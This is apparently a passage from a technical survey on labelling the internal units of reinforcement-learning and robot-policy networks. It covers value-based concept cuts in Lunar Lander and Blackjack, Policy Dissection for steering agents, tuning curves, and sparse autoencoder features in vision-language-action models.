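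Removing 50 units related to obstacles had almost no effect on the agents that had to reach a point. Reachable spots could be predicted well even from untrained networks, so this concept was easy to decode without being important. By contrast, removing just six units related to the target's distance drastically reduced performance.

### Collisions without a collision sensor

The cases so far involve board positions or images. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva et al., 2023) studies an agent whose input is much more like the lander's state. The agent receives only seven continuous numbers: the three coordinates of its goal, its own three coordinates and the direction it is facing. It cannot see or feel walls, but it still reached the goal in 95% of runs through houses it had never visited, mostly by following the walls.

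An agent that follows walls has to notice when it hits one. Wijmans and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision, using the simulator's record as the label. The probe was right 98% of the time on new data. When they trained it again with a penalty on the weights and kept only the ten of 3,072 units with the largest weights, it still reached 96% accuracy.

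When Wijmans and colleagues plotted the activations of these ten units, the states fell into four groups: collisions, forward moves without a collision, left turns, and right turns. They refer to "collision-detection neurons", but the 96% is for all ten units together and does not measure how well any one of them detects collisions.

This result matters for the lander because it shows that a continuous input doesn't rule out clear concepts. A forward action normally moves the agent 0.25 metres, but a wall prevents this. The simulated physics sets the boundary between a collision and free movement, so it doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of interval. The concept also involves a change over time, and agents without memory almost never reached the goal.

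### Concepts from users and language models

If neither the rules nor the simulator defines a concept, the people who want an explanation could supply it. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) describes a method that explains an agent's decisions in terms the user chooses. The user labels example states for each concept, and a classifier learns to apply the concept to other states. The method then answers questions about why the agent chose one course of action over another. The researchers tested the explanations in user studies and list the effort of collecting concepts as an open issue.

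For the lander, a user could label a few hundred states as "fast descent" or "not fast", and the classifier would learn that person's threshold. Another user might have a different threshold, which could change the explanation of a unit. The method makes the threshold explicit and ties it to one person's judgement, which is useful if that person has to rely on the explanation.

A language model can supply a first definition instead. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) built agents that choose actions partly by logical rules, such as moving right if the player is to the left of a ladder. Positions on an Atari screen are numbers, so "left of" needs a definition that suits the game. In Kangaroo, a ladder is useful only if it is on the player's platform. In Skiing, a flag matters only while it is still ahead.

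GRAIL represents each such predicate by a small neural network. Its input is the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, divided by the size of the screen, and its output is a degree of truth between 0 and 1. A language model first writes a generic version of the predicate as a short program. The agent then learns its own version by minimising

L = L_task + (1 − γt/T) · c · L_alignment

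Here L_task falls as the agent gets more reward, and L_alignment measures how much the learned predicate differs from the language model's program on a 49 by 49 grid of relative positions. The constant c sets the strength of this guidance. If γ is 1, the guidance decreases from the first step (t = 0) and reaches zero at the last (t = T).

Shindo and colleagues first trained the agents on versions of the games without enemies. The table shows the average total reward, with Claude as the language model:

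| Source of the predicates' definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Language model, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL | 3,625 | 981 |

In Kangaroo, neither the language model's definition nor reward was enough without the other. In Seaquest, reward alone did nearly as well as GRAIL.

In the full games, agents with learned concepts achieved the designers' goal less often than agents with hand-written predicates in Kangaroo, but more often in Seaquest. In Kangaroo, the GRAIL agent earned the highest reward but completed the level only 0.79 times per run, compared with 3.48 times for an agent with hand-written predicates. In Seaquest, an agent with hand-written predicates earned the highest reward, but only GRAIL agents achieved the goal of rescuing all the divers.

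The meaning of a learned predicate can also drift from its name. Some versions of "left of ladder" were true for a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" was biased toward the top of the screen, where the reward is highest. During training in Kangaroo, performance improved as the predicates moved further from the language model's definitions. The new meaning may suit the game better, but a reader who sees only the name would misunderstand the rule.

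GRAIL builds concepts into an agent and does not label the units of an existing one. Its predicates could serve as a vocabulary for labeling units, since they divide continuous positions in a way that matters for the task. They should come from a different agent than the one under study, so that they are independent of the units being labeled. GRAIL also needs people or language models to supply the list of predicates and the rules, and a program to read the object positions from the game's memory.

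### Which property of a task matters

Discrete states are neither necessary nor sufficient for a task to supply concepts. The blind agent receives continuous numbers, yet collisions are a clear concept. Most of the 256 values of an Atari byte, although discrete, correspond to no concept. Discrete states do help when the rules of a game distinguish between them, as in chess or in Blackjack, where Jiang and colleagues also labelled units.

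Access to a simulator makes labels easy to obtain, and for some concepts the simulator is the only practical source. Wijmans and colleagues could not have trained their probe without the simulator's record of collisions, because the blind agent's input doesn't include whether it has hit a wall. But the lander's simulator is just as accessible, and access to it does not supply the missing concepts.

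Tasks with an established human vocabulary come closer to supplying the concepts that matching methods need. Chess players developed theirs over centuries, and programmers had turned much of it into code before AlphaZero existed. But that code contains judgements about how to evaluate positions. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of the Stockfish 8 engine was arbitrary and that another engine or a grandmaster would evaluate positions differently. When a probe for "threats" scores low, the network may not be computing threats, or it may be weighing them differently from Stockfish.

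Unlike passed pawns, collisions can be defined without a tradition of expert knowledge. But a program can detect both, and neither concept was defined in order to explain a network. The boundaries of such concepts can come from the rules of a game, a physical event, a task's definition of success or settled usage among experts. By this standard, the lander task has a few good concepts, including leg contact, a crash and leaving the screen. It has none for descent speed or tilt, which the policy has to control for most of a landing.

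A shortage of concepts is only part of the reason so few units in agents have labels. McGrath and colleagues had the activations of every unit in AlphaZero and the value of every concept for the same positions. They could have used these to search for the concept that best matches each unit, but they chose to study whole layers instead.

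## Deriving concepts from the agent's value function

Jiang and colleagues searched an agent's network for single units that match concepts. In the first version of their study, from February 2025, they divided the lander's continuous variables into intervals by hand and left automated methods to future work. In a revised version, they divided each variable where the agent's value estimate changes most. This estimate reflects what the agent has learned about future reward, so these boundaries may matter to the agent even if people have no words for them.

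### Cutting a variable by value

Suppose researchers have recorded n states and the agent's estimate V of the value of each. (A deep Q-network doesn't output V directly, but its highest Q-value in a state estimates the same quantity.) A cut at a threshold τ puts n_L states below the threshold and n_R above it. Its score is the amount by which it reduces the variance of V:

Δ(τ) = Var(V) − [(n_L/n) · Var(V_L) + (n_R/n) · Var(V_R)]

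Here V_L and V_R are the values on the two sides. If m_L and m_R are the averages of these values, the same score can be written as

Δ(τ) = (n_L · n_R / n²) · (m_L − m_R)²

A cut therefore scores highly if the average value differs greatly between the two sides and both sides contain many states.

For example, suppose six states have vertical velocities of −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and 0, and values of 20, 40, 30, 110, 130 and 120. The variance of the six values is 2,092. There are five places to cut:

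| Cut between | Average value below | Average value above | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 and −0.5 | 20 | 86 | 605 |
| −0.5 and −0.4 | 30 | 97.5 | 1,013 |
| −0.4 and −0.2 | 30 | 120 | 2,025 |
| −0.2 and −0.1 | 50 | 125 | 1,250 |
| −0.1 and 0 | 66 | 120 | 405 |

The best cut is at about −0.3 and removes 97% of the variance. "Fast descent" would then mean a velocity below −0.3.

Each cut adds an interval, and the elbow method is a way to decide when to stop. It plots the variance that remains within the intervals against the number of intervals, and the chosen number is where the curve flattens. In the example, the remaining variance is 2,092 with one interval, 67 with two, 42 with three and 17 with four, so the bend is at two. Jiang and colleagues used four intervals. Four intervals for each of the six continuous variables, plus the two leg contacts, make a vocabulary of 26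 concepts.

The remaining steps resemble those of Mu and Andreas. Jiang and colleagues sampled 10,000 states and used the same activation threshold of zero and minimum activity of 5%. For each remaining unit in the second hidden layer, they used a beam search of width 10 to look for the best formula of up to five concepts. In the first version's pseudocode, the search combines the formulas in the beam only with each other, whereas Mu and Andreas extend each formula by every concept in the vocabulary. A concept missing from the ten best formulas after the first round therefore can't be used in later ones, so the search may miss better formulas.

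### Earlier uses of value-based cuts

Researchers were dividing continuous states by value long before anyone used the resulting regions to label units. In *Tree Based Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning*, Uther and Veloso (1998) adapted regression trees to tasks whose states had not already been divided. A regression tree predicts a number by repeatedly splitting data. Uther and Veloso wanted agents to learn efficiently by treating similar states alike, so the regions had to be useful to the agent but did not have to be meaningful to people.

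Criteria other than value can also guide splitting. In *Variable Resolution Discretization in Optimal Control*, Munos and Moore (2002) compared many rules for choosing the next split. Some used the value function, some the policy, and some the effect of a change in one region on the value of others.

*Adaptive Tile Coding for Value Function Approximation* compares value and policy as criteria for dividing an agent's states into regions. Its agents began with four large regions and split one in half whenever learning stalled. They chose either the split that would change the value estimate most or the one that would change the most actions. Splitting by policy eventually produced better policies in both test tasks. In one task, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding puddles. Splitting by value created many small regions around the puddles, where penalties make the value change steeply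 but the best action hardly varies.

A vocabulary based on value may also draw fine distinctions where the agent's behaviour is uniform and coarse ones where it changes. Bewley and Lawry (2020), in *TripleTree*, avoid relying on value alone by scoring each split in a decision tree on a weighted mix of how well it separates actions, values and the changes in state from one step to the next. In a simple driving task, they found regions where value varied a lot but actions and state changes did not.

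They then applied the method to a trained agent in the version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power. They grew a tree with 450 regions from 100,000 recorded states. Their plots show that the agent's use of the main engine changes abruptly at a vertical velocity of 0 and an altitude of about 1. These thresholds reflect what the agent does, so they would be good candidates for a vocabulary. However, each region of the tree can restrict several variables at once, which makes it harder to describe than an interval of one variable.

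### Where the boundaries fall in the lander

The first version of Jiang and colleagues' study mentions these hand-set boundaries in its formulas and examples:

| Variable | Boundaries mentioned |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.4 |
| Altitude | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Horizontal velocity | −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Vertical velocity | −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 |
| Angle | −0.15, 0, 0.15 |
| Angular velocity | −0.1, 0 |

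The highest altitude interval in this version starts at 0.7. In the revised version, the highest interval, Y4, is above 1.37 in the table of thresholds but above 0.91 in the text. The table is probably more reliable because it defines the intervals used in the formulas.

The difference changes what Y4 means. The lander starts at an altitude of about 1.41, according to the task's source code, *lunar_lander.py*. If it fell from rest with its engine off, it would drop below 1.37 after about 12 steps and below 0.91 after about 41. With the table's threshold, Y4 therefore means something like "the flight has just begun", whereas the hand-set interval above 0.7 covers the upper half of the descent.

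The source code also shows why value needs careful interpretation in this task. Most of the reward at each step is the change in a score Φ, which depends on position (x, y), velocity (vₓ, v_y), angle θ and the number of legs on the ground:

Φ = −100·√(x² + y²) − 100·√(vₓ² + v_y²) − 100·|θ| + 10·(legs on the ground)

Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the current one. An upright lander at rest directly above the pad, at an altitude of 1.4, can still gain about 260 points before fuel costs if it lands perfectly: 140 for getting closer, 20 for its legs and 100 for landing. At an altitude of 0.2, it can gain only about 140. The lander is equally safe at both altitudes, but it has more reward left to collect at the higher one. Cuts on altitude may therefore partly reflect how the designers spread the reward over the flight.

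A cut can also fall where nothing special happens. Suppose the value rises at a constant rate with altitude and the states are evenly spread. The best single cut is in the middle and removes 75% of the variance, although the middle is no different from any other point. With K equal intervals, 1/K² of the variance remains, which is 25% for two intervals, 11% for three, 6% for four and 4% for five. This curve flattens at around three or four intervals, so an elbow at four is not evidence that the variable has four natural ranges.

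Finally, the value estimate depends on the units, because the network computes it from them. If an influential unit becomes active at a vertical velocity of −0.2, the value estimate may start to change there too, and a cut may fall nearby. This could help find boundaries that matter to the network, but a match with such an interval is weaker evidence than a match with Broden's independently drawn outlines. Two possible remedies are to calculate values from the recorded rewards, as Bewley and Lawry do, or to take the cuts from a different agent.

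### Distinctions that value-based cuts miss

The correct action depends on whether the lander is left or right of the pad, but the reward is symmetric about the pad. If the value estimate and the sampled states are also symmetric, the average value is the same on both sides and a cut at x = 0 scores zero. A vocabulary built this way could lack "left of the pad" and "right of the pad" even if some units represent them. Real agents are not perfectly symmetric. Bewley and Lawry's agent, for example, obtained more reward when it approached from the left. The method might then place a cut near zero, but only because the agent handles one side worse than the other.

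Cutting one variable at a time can also miss interactions between variables. Suppose the value is 100 when horizontal position and angle have the same sign and 0 when they have opposite signs, and all four combinations are equally common:

| | Angle below 0 | Angle above 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the pad (x below 0) | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Right of the pad (x above 0) | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

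A cut at x = 0 leaves an average of 50 on both sides, so it removes none of the variance. Neither does a cut at an angle of 0, though the two cuts together would remove all of it. If both signs of the angle are equally common at every position, no other single cut on x removes any variance either.

The real task has a milder form of this interaction. *lunar_lander.py* includes a hand-written controller whose target angle is 0.5x + vₓ, limited to between −0.4 and 0.4. If the lander has no horizontal velocity, the target is 0.2 at x = 0.4 and −0.2 at x = −0.4, so a tilt that helps on one side of the pad hurts on the other. The value also depends on the size of the tilt and the distance from the pad, so the method would still find some cuts, but they might not include the cuts at zero needed to express the interaction.

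This is a known weakness of decision trees that choose each split for its immediate benefit. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error of such trees for this pattern, known as XOR, when many variables are irrelevant. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) explains that searching two splits ahead can find the right pair of variables.

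Cutting each variable separately is even more limited than growing a greedy tree. A tree that happens to split on position can then split on angle within each half, where angle now makes a difference. Separate cuts can't do this because each variable is cut over all states at once. The later search for formulas could combine position and angle, since "(left AND angle below 0) OR (right AND angle above 0)" needs only four concepts, but only if the vocabulary contains the boundaries at zero for both variables, as Jiang and colleagues' hand-set vocabulary did.

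### The labels of lander units

In the revised version, Jiang and colleagues report an IoU of 0.984 for unit 19, 0.999 for unit 41 and 0.840 for unit 9. The first version gives different formulas for units 19 and 41. In it, unit 19 is active when at least one leg touches the ground, rather than both. The formula for unit 41 is completely different from the revised one, with the unit active when the lander is nearly upright and its left leg is off the ground.

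These changes probably don't come from retraining. In both versions, the output of unit 5 falls from 4.00 to −4.48 in the same test, and two separately trained networks would be very unlikely to produce the same two numbers in a unit with the same index. If the network is the same, the new vocabulary or a new sample of states changed the explanation of unit 41. This would be a real example of the problem in the invented lander data, where moving a threshold changed a unit's explanation from speed detector to altitude detector.

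Thresholds cannot explain the change for unit 19, because the leg contacts are yes-or-no values in both versions. "Either leg" and "both legs" differ only in states where exactly one leg touches the ground, and these may be rare. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 states have both legs down and 20 have only one. A unit that is active exactly when both legs are down would still have an IoU of 0.99 with "either leg". Which formula gets the higher IoU could depend on a few moments around touchdown. Researchers could settle the question by collecting more states with a single leg on the ground.

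The meaning of unit 41's near-perfect score of 0.999 depends on how often the unit is active. The method allows formulas that are always true, such as "left leg down OR NOT left leg down", so a unit that is active in 99.9% of states can score 0.999 without representing anything in particular. Jiang and colleagues exclude units that are rarely active, but not those that are almost always active.

Unit 41's IoU of 0.999 is far above the 0.18 expected by chance if the unit and its formula are each true in 30% of the states, but barely above the 0.998 expected if each is true in 99.9%. The unit's activity rate should therefore be reported with the score. Unit 9's score of 0.840 would likewise be unimpressive if the unit were active 84% of the time.

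Jiang and colleagues also found that units in wider networks matched their formulas less well, possibly because a wider layer can spread a concept over several units, none of which matches it closely. In AlexNet, widening the last convolutional layer increased the number of detectors. The two results are compatible because a wider layer can contain more well-matched units and still have a lower average score. Since IoU depends on activity rates, it would help to know whether units in the wider networks are active less often.

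The first version reports similar structures in an agent trained with PPO, a different learning algorithm, on the continuous version of the task. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that networks tend to divide the landing task in similar ways. However, they don't describe any of that agent's units or give scores for them, so the claim is hard to assess.

### Blackjack

Blackjack avoids most of these problems because its state is already discrete. According to Gymnasium's *Blackjack*, the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The agent sees its sum, the dealer's face-up card and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. It can take another card (hit) or stop (stick). Jiang and colleagues used one concept for each sum, one for each dealer card, and two for the ace.

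The table gives the results from the first version. The last column is the unit's weight for sticking minus its weight for hitting, so a positive number means the unit favours sticking.

| Unit | Formula in words | IoU | Effect on sticking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Sum from 17 to 21 | 0.92 | +0.214 |
| 13 | Sum from 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.459 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.112 |
| 6 | Sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | +0.267 |
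| 60 | Sum of 20 or 21 without an ace, dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | +0.120 |

(The paper describes three layers of 64 hidden units, but the units in the second layer can only have direct weights on the two actions if it is the last hidden layer.)

The effects mostly make sense. For example, unit 17 favours drawing another card when the dealer's card is strong, which matches normal strategy. The description of unit 60 is Jiang and colleagues' own summary, because the printed formula lacks brackets and can be read in more than one way.

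The rules let us estimate how often each formula is true. Cards come from an infinite deck in which every rank from ace to king is equally likely, and jacks, queens and kings count as 10. The dealer shows a card worth 7 to 10 in 54% of games, because seven of the 13 ranks have those values. For an IoU of 0.89, unit 17 must be active in roughly 48% to 60% of states. A unit active that often but unrelated to the dealer's card would have an IoU of at most about 0.40, so the match is clearly real.

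Unit 6 has the same IoU, but the evidence is much weaker. Only 21 of the 169 equally likely ways to deal two cards give a sum of 9, 10 or 11, so the formula is true for the other 88% of opening hands. A unit that was always active would score about 0.88 on them. This is only an estimate, because the sampled states also include later hands, but unit 6 may have little to do with those three sums.

The formula for unit 13 uses all five concepts that the length limit allows, one for each sum from 6 to 10. If the unit were active for every sum up to 10, the best five sums would still be 6 to 10, because 4 and 5 are the rarest. The IoU on opening hands would then be 0.89. The formula may therefore start at 6 only because of the length limit. Adding concepts such as "sum of at most 10" would solve this, since one of them could replace a whole list of sums.

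The revised version also mentions card-counting strategies, but the agent cannot count cards because its state contains no record of earlier cards. Counting is also useless with an infinite deck, as Gymnasium's *Solving Blackjack with Tabular Q-Learning* points out.

The game is small enough to check every label completely. Without a usable ace, the player's sum can be anything from 4 to 21, and with one it can be anything from 12 to 21. With ten possible dealer cards, this gives 280 states in which the player has to decide. Researchers could list a unit's output in all of them and see where the formula is wrong.

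### The perturbation tests

To validate the labels, Jiang and colleagues changed a state so that a unit's formula became false, then checked whether the unit became inactive and the agent chose another action. In the test of unit 5, moving the lander to x = −0.24 not only made the unit inactive but also switched the agent's action from the left engine to the main engine. They did the same for three units in Blackjack, always with no usable ace:

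| Unit | Change to the hand | Unit's output | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Sum from 20 to 14, dealer shows 9 | 2.04 to −1.03 | Stick to hit |
| 13 | Sum from 6 to 17, dealer shows 9 | 2.04 to −6.89 | Hit to stick |
| 17 | Dealer's card from 9 to 5, sum of 15 | 1.07 to −0.92 | Hit to stick |

All four units became inactive as their formulas predicted. This is some evidence that the formulas describe what activates the units, but the researchers tested only one example per unit, which they chose themselves. A stricter test would use many random changes, including some that should make no difference. It could also test other parts of a formula. The formula for unit 5, for instance, implies that the unit would become active again at x = −0.24 if the angle rose from 0.13 to 0.16.

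The changes in action are much weaker evidence about the units because changing the input affects many units at once, as with the edited photographs. When the sum goes from 6 to 17, the formula for unit 13 becomes false and the formula for unit 28, which also favours sticking, becomes true. Any competent player would hit on 6 and stick on 17, so we would expect the switch whatever unit 13 does. Moving the lander to the other side of the pad has the same problem.

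The published weights allow a rough estimate of a single unit's effect on the decision. If unit 17 passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, then when it becomes inactive, the value of sticking relative to hitting rises by 0.112 × 1.07, or about 0.12. If the agent originally valued hitting over sticking by more than 0.12, losing unit 17 alone could not have changed its decision. Jiang and colleagues could check this by reporting the two Q-values. They could also apply the combined test suggested for unit 19, changing the dealer's card to 5 while holding unit 17 at 1.07.

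## Matching units to continuous variables and events instead of predicates

Value-based intervals still turn each continuous variable into a set of true-or-false predicates. Researchers can skip this step by comparing a unit's activation with the variable itself, or with events in the agent's behaviour. They then don't have to decide how fast a descent must be to count as "fast", although they usually still need thresholds elsewhere in the method.

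### Policy Dissection

*Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that is meant to let people steer a trained agent without retraining it. The idea comes from neuroscience, where stimulating different areas of a monkey's motor cortex produces different movements. The method starts from a list of kinematic attributes, such as speed, height and yaw (the direction the body faces), and searches for one unit that controls each of them.

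They run the agent for five episodes and record every unit and every attribute at each step. A short-time Fourier transform then cuts each of these series into overlapping windows of 64 steps and measures how strongly each frequency occurs in each window:

STFT(d, ω | x) = Σₜ xₜ · W(t − d) · e^(−iωt)

Here x is the series, d is the centre of the window, ω is the frequency, and W fades out the edges of the window. The squared size of this number, for all windows and frequencies, forms a table called a spectrogram (SG). For an attribute s, the method picks the unit z whose spectrogram is closest on average over the episodes:

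m = the unit z with the smallest average ‖SG(z) − SG(s)‖

The double bars stand for the distance between the two tables, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.

Policy Dissection leaves most units unexplained because it looks for a unit to match each attribute, rather than a concept to match each unit as Network Dissection does. One of the driving agents has two hidden layers of 256 units each, so matching units to speed and to the distance from the side of the road labels at most two of the 512. Policy Dissection also returns a unit for every attribute, however poor the match, because it has no equivalent of Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04.

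To steer the agent, a person presses a key that replaces the chosen unit's output with a constant v for a while. The rest of the network keeps running. The sign of v depends on p, the average phase difference between unit and attribute at the attribute's strongest frequency:

ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π, and v = c · ρ

ρ is 1 if the unit and the attribute rise and fall together, and −1 if they move in opposite directions. The constant c, which Li and colleagues usually found by trial and error, sets the strength. To make the car brake, they set a unit that rises with speed to a negative value. To get a backflip from a two-legged robot that had only learned to move forward, they activated the units for height, pitch and knee force together and chose by hand when to stop.

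### Driving and walking with a human in the loop

The driving agents trained on maps with about two other cars and no obstacles. The 20 test maps had about six cars each, as well as traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people with driving licences took part. The table shows the results for an agent trained with PPO, where the cost counts collisions:

| Who controls the car | Success rate | Cost per run | Steps with human input |
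|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 75% | 3.37 | none |
| Agent, with a human activating units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| Agent, with a human taking over steering and throttle | 92% | 0.32 | 30.58 |
| Human alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.57 |

People who drove without the agent also succeeded 95% of the time, so the higher success rate mainly reflects human judgement about when to brake or change lanes. The small number of key presses is better evidence that the units have roughly the expected effect, because otherwise a person could hardly drive this well with only two or three interventions per run.

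The walking test used a four-legged robot that senses its own joints and orientation but cannot see. It had learned to cross uneven ground before the researchers placed it among trees. Alone, it covered an average distance of 6.55. When a person who could see the obstacles steered it by activating its yaw and speed units, it covered 16.94, close to the 18.64 covered by a robot with a camera that had trained among the obstacles.

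Neither set of results includes a run in which the person controlled randomly chosen units. That comparison would show how much the frequency matching contributes, since a person might also learn to use other units that happen to affect speed or direction.

In a third test, Li and colleagues replaced the human with a controller that automatically adjusted the yaw unit of another four-legged robot. The robot followed a target direction about as precisely as when it received the direction as an input, but it responded slightly more slowly. However, this network had been trained with direction commands, so it is less surprising that one of its units could turn the robot.

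### What matching frequencies can and cannot show

A close match between spectrograms shows that a unit and an attribute vary at similar frequencies at similar times. The unit might control the attribute, respond to it, or respond to something else that varies at those frequencies. When a robot walks, most of its joints move at the frequency of its stride, so many units and attributes may share that frequency.

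Spectrograms also discard phase. In a steady oscillation, speed and acceleration have the same frequency, but acceleration is a quarter of a cycle ahead. With phase discarded, a unit that tracks acceleration could match speed well. The formula for ρ would then give 0, and the method would set the unit's output to zero instead of using it to accelerate.

Differences in scale can affect the match more than differences in rhythm. Suppose an attribute has a power of 1 at a single frequency. One unit has the same rhythm but a power of 9, and another is silent, with a power of 0. Their distances from the attribute are 8 and 1, so the method would choose the silent unit. Rescaling all series to the same spread first would prevent this, but the published formula does not include that step.

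The intervention makes a match convincing. If the car repeatedly slows down when a unit is overwritten, the unit affects speed, whatever its spectrogram looks like. This supports an output-based explanation, but doesn't show which states activate the unit without the intervention.

Li and colleagues also tracked two units of the driving agent during training. The mismatch between one unit and speed fell quickly while the success rate rose, which they interpret as the unit specialising. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they chose the unit for its match with speed at the end of training. They also rescaled the mismatch to run from 0 to 1, so the values don't show how good the final match is.

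Some agents may also not represent each attribute with a single unit. *How Do You Act?* (2020) examined one agent on three control tasks and found no strong correlation between single units and the agent's actions. But successful runs had characteristic patterns of activity across units, and the agent earned much less reward when ablation distorted these patterns.

### Tuning curves

Neuroscientists usually describe a sensory cell by its tuning curve. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define it as a plot of the cell's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line. The same plot works for a unit in the lander network. For vertical velocity v and activation a, it shows

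f(v) = E[a | v]

which is the average activation over all recorded states with that velocity. Unlike Policy Dissection, this method can describe every unit, and it needs no labels beyond the numbers already in the state.

The following invented example shows what an activation threshold loses:

| Vertical velocity | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |
| −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
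| −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 |

With a threshold of zero, all three units are active in the last four states, and all have an IoU of 1 with "velocity below −0.15". But unit A's activation varies with how fast the lander is falling, unit B's only indicates whether it is falling faster than some limit, and unit C is most active at a velocity of about −0.3. A later layer could use unit A, but not unit B, to tell a descent at −0.5 from one at −0.2. Correlation with the predicate is 0.83 for unit A, 1 for unit B and 0.88 for unit C, which shows that units A and C do not match the predicate perfectly, but not how they behave.

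An intermediate activation can be more informative than a high one. Butts and Goldman calculated how well each stimulus can be identified from the response of a typical cell with a bell-shaped tuning curve. With little noise, stimuli about 37 degrees from the cell's preferred angle were easiest to identify, because the curve is steep there and a small change in the stimulus changes the firing rate a lot. With four times as much noise, stimuli at the peak were easiest to identify. Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, which are mostly at the peak.

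The lander's units have no random noise, but the other seven components of the state have a similar effect. Two states with the same vertical velocity can activate a unit differently because their altitudes differ. A regression can measure how much each variable contributes:

a ≈ w₁·(horizontal position) + w₂·(vertical position) + … + b

For the first hidden layer, this formula is exact before the rectified linear function is applied, because each unit computes a weighted sum of the eight numbers. The weights therefore describe the unit completely. In deeper layers the relationship can be nonlinear, and a linear formula may not capture it.

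Correlated variables cause the same problem for tuning curves as for predicates, and varying one variable at a time can again produce unrealistic states. Averaging can also hide interactions between variables. If a unit's activation rises with tilt on one side of the pad and falls with tilt on the other, its average curve for tilt may be flat.

A curve is also harder to communicate than a label. With 64 units and eight variables, a single layer has 512 curves, which someone still has to describe in words. Dwivedi's team had to do this for the navigation agents when they described a unit by its activation at different distances from a target.

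### Sparse autoencoders

Recent work on agents has shifted to large robot policies called vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward. OpenVLA, one of the best studied, has seven billion parameters and 4,096 units in each layer. Many of these units are probably polysemantic, so researchers usually look for meaning in combinations of units.

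They find these combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe the standard form. For a layer's activations x, the autoencoder computes a non-negative strength αᵢ for each feature i and then a reconstruction:

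x̂ = b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Each uᵢ is a learned direction in the space of activations, and there are usually several times as many features as units. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₘ)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most strengths end up at zero.

Suppose two units have activations of 1.2 and 1.6. With one feature per unit, the feature strengths add up to 2.8. If the autoencoder has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single feature with a strength of 2 reproduces both activations at a lower penalty. If this combination keeps occurring when the gripper closes, the feature may be easy to label even though neither unit is.

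A label for such a feature describes a direction in the layer rather than a single unit. Rotating all the axes, as in the rotation test, would invalidate many unit labels, but the feature directions would rotate too and keep their labels. Researchers can still use the matching methods from image classifiers, since each feature has one strength per input, just as a unit has one activation, but they need something to match each feature to.

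### Events in robot rollouts

Jin and colleagues used events they had found from the movement of the robot's hand. A rollout had about four to seven keyframes, the moments underlying these events. The researchers kept a cluster of similar keyframes as an event only if it occurred in at least half of a task's rollouts. This left between 35 and 61 events for each set of ten tasks.

They then scored every feature by how its strength changed within five steps on either side of each keyframe. The score is high if the strength briefly peaks at the keyframe or shifts there to a higher or lower level. They subtracted the window's average before scoring, so constant strong activity does not raise the score. This ranks features by how well their changes coincide with events, which is less specific than a label such as "release".

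To test the features, they had to intervene while the robot was running. They first replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and changed nothing else. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to 0% at two layers, 0.2% at a third and 34.8% at the last, even though the reconstructions captured between 91% and 99.9% of the variance in its activations. OpenVLA chooses each movement from 256 discrete values, so a small error can change the choice, and the errors build up, often until the robot stops moving. The other policy, π0.5, stayed above 95% at every layer tested.

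A reconstruction can thus be almost perfect by the usual measure and still omit what the policy needs. For the remaining tests, Jin and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the change caused by editing a feature:

h′ = h + (reconstruction with the edit − reconstruction without it)

The table shows success rates after setting single features to zero throughout a rollout. Ranges cover four layers.

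| Part of the policy | No edit | Features that change at events | Features most active on average | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action part | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

Events helped identify important features in OpenVLA, where features that change at events mattered more than features that are merely active. They helped little in the action part of π0.5, because removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from working.

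The effects were not specific to the events either. Suppressing a feature lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 17.8 percentage points on the task where the researchers had found its event, and by 17.3 points on a different task. The researchers think many of these features are involved in movements common to all tasks, such as reaching and grasping.

In the action part of π0.5, Jin and colleagues partly suppressed the best autoencoder feature for each task, then shifted the activations by the same distance in other directions. Success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the feature, to 83.0% with the best single unit and to 89.0% with a random direction. The feature had the largest effect, but the best unit's effect was not much smaller. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a clear effect.

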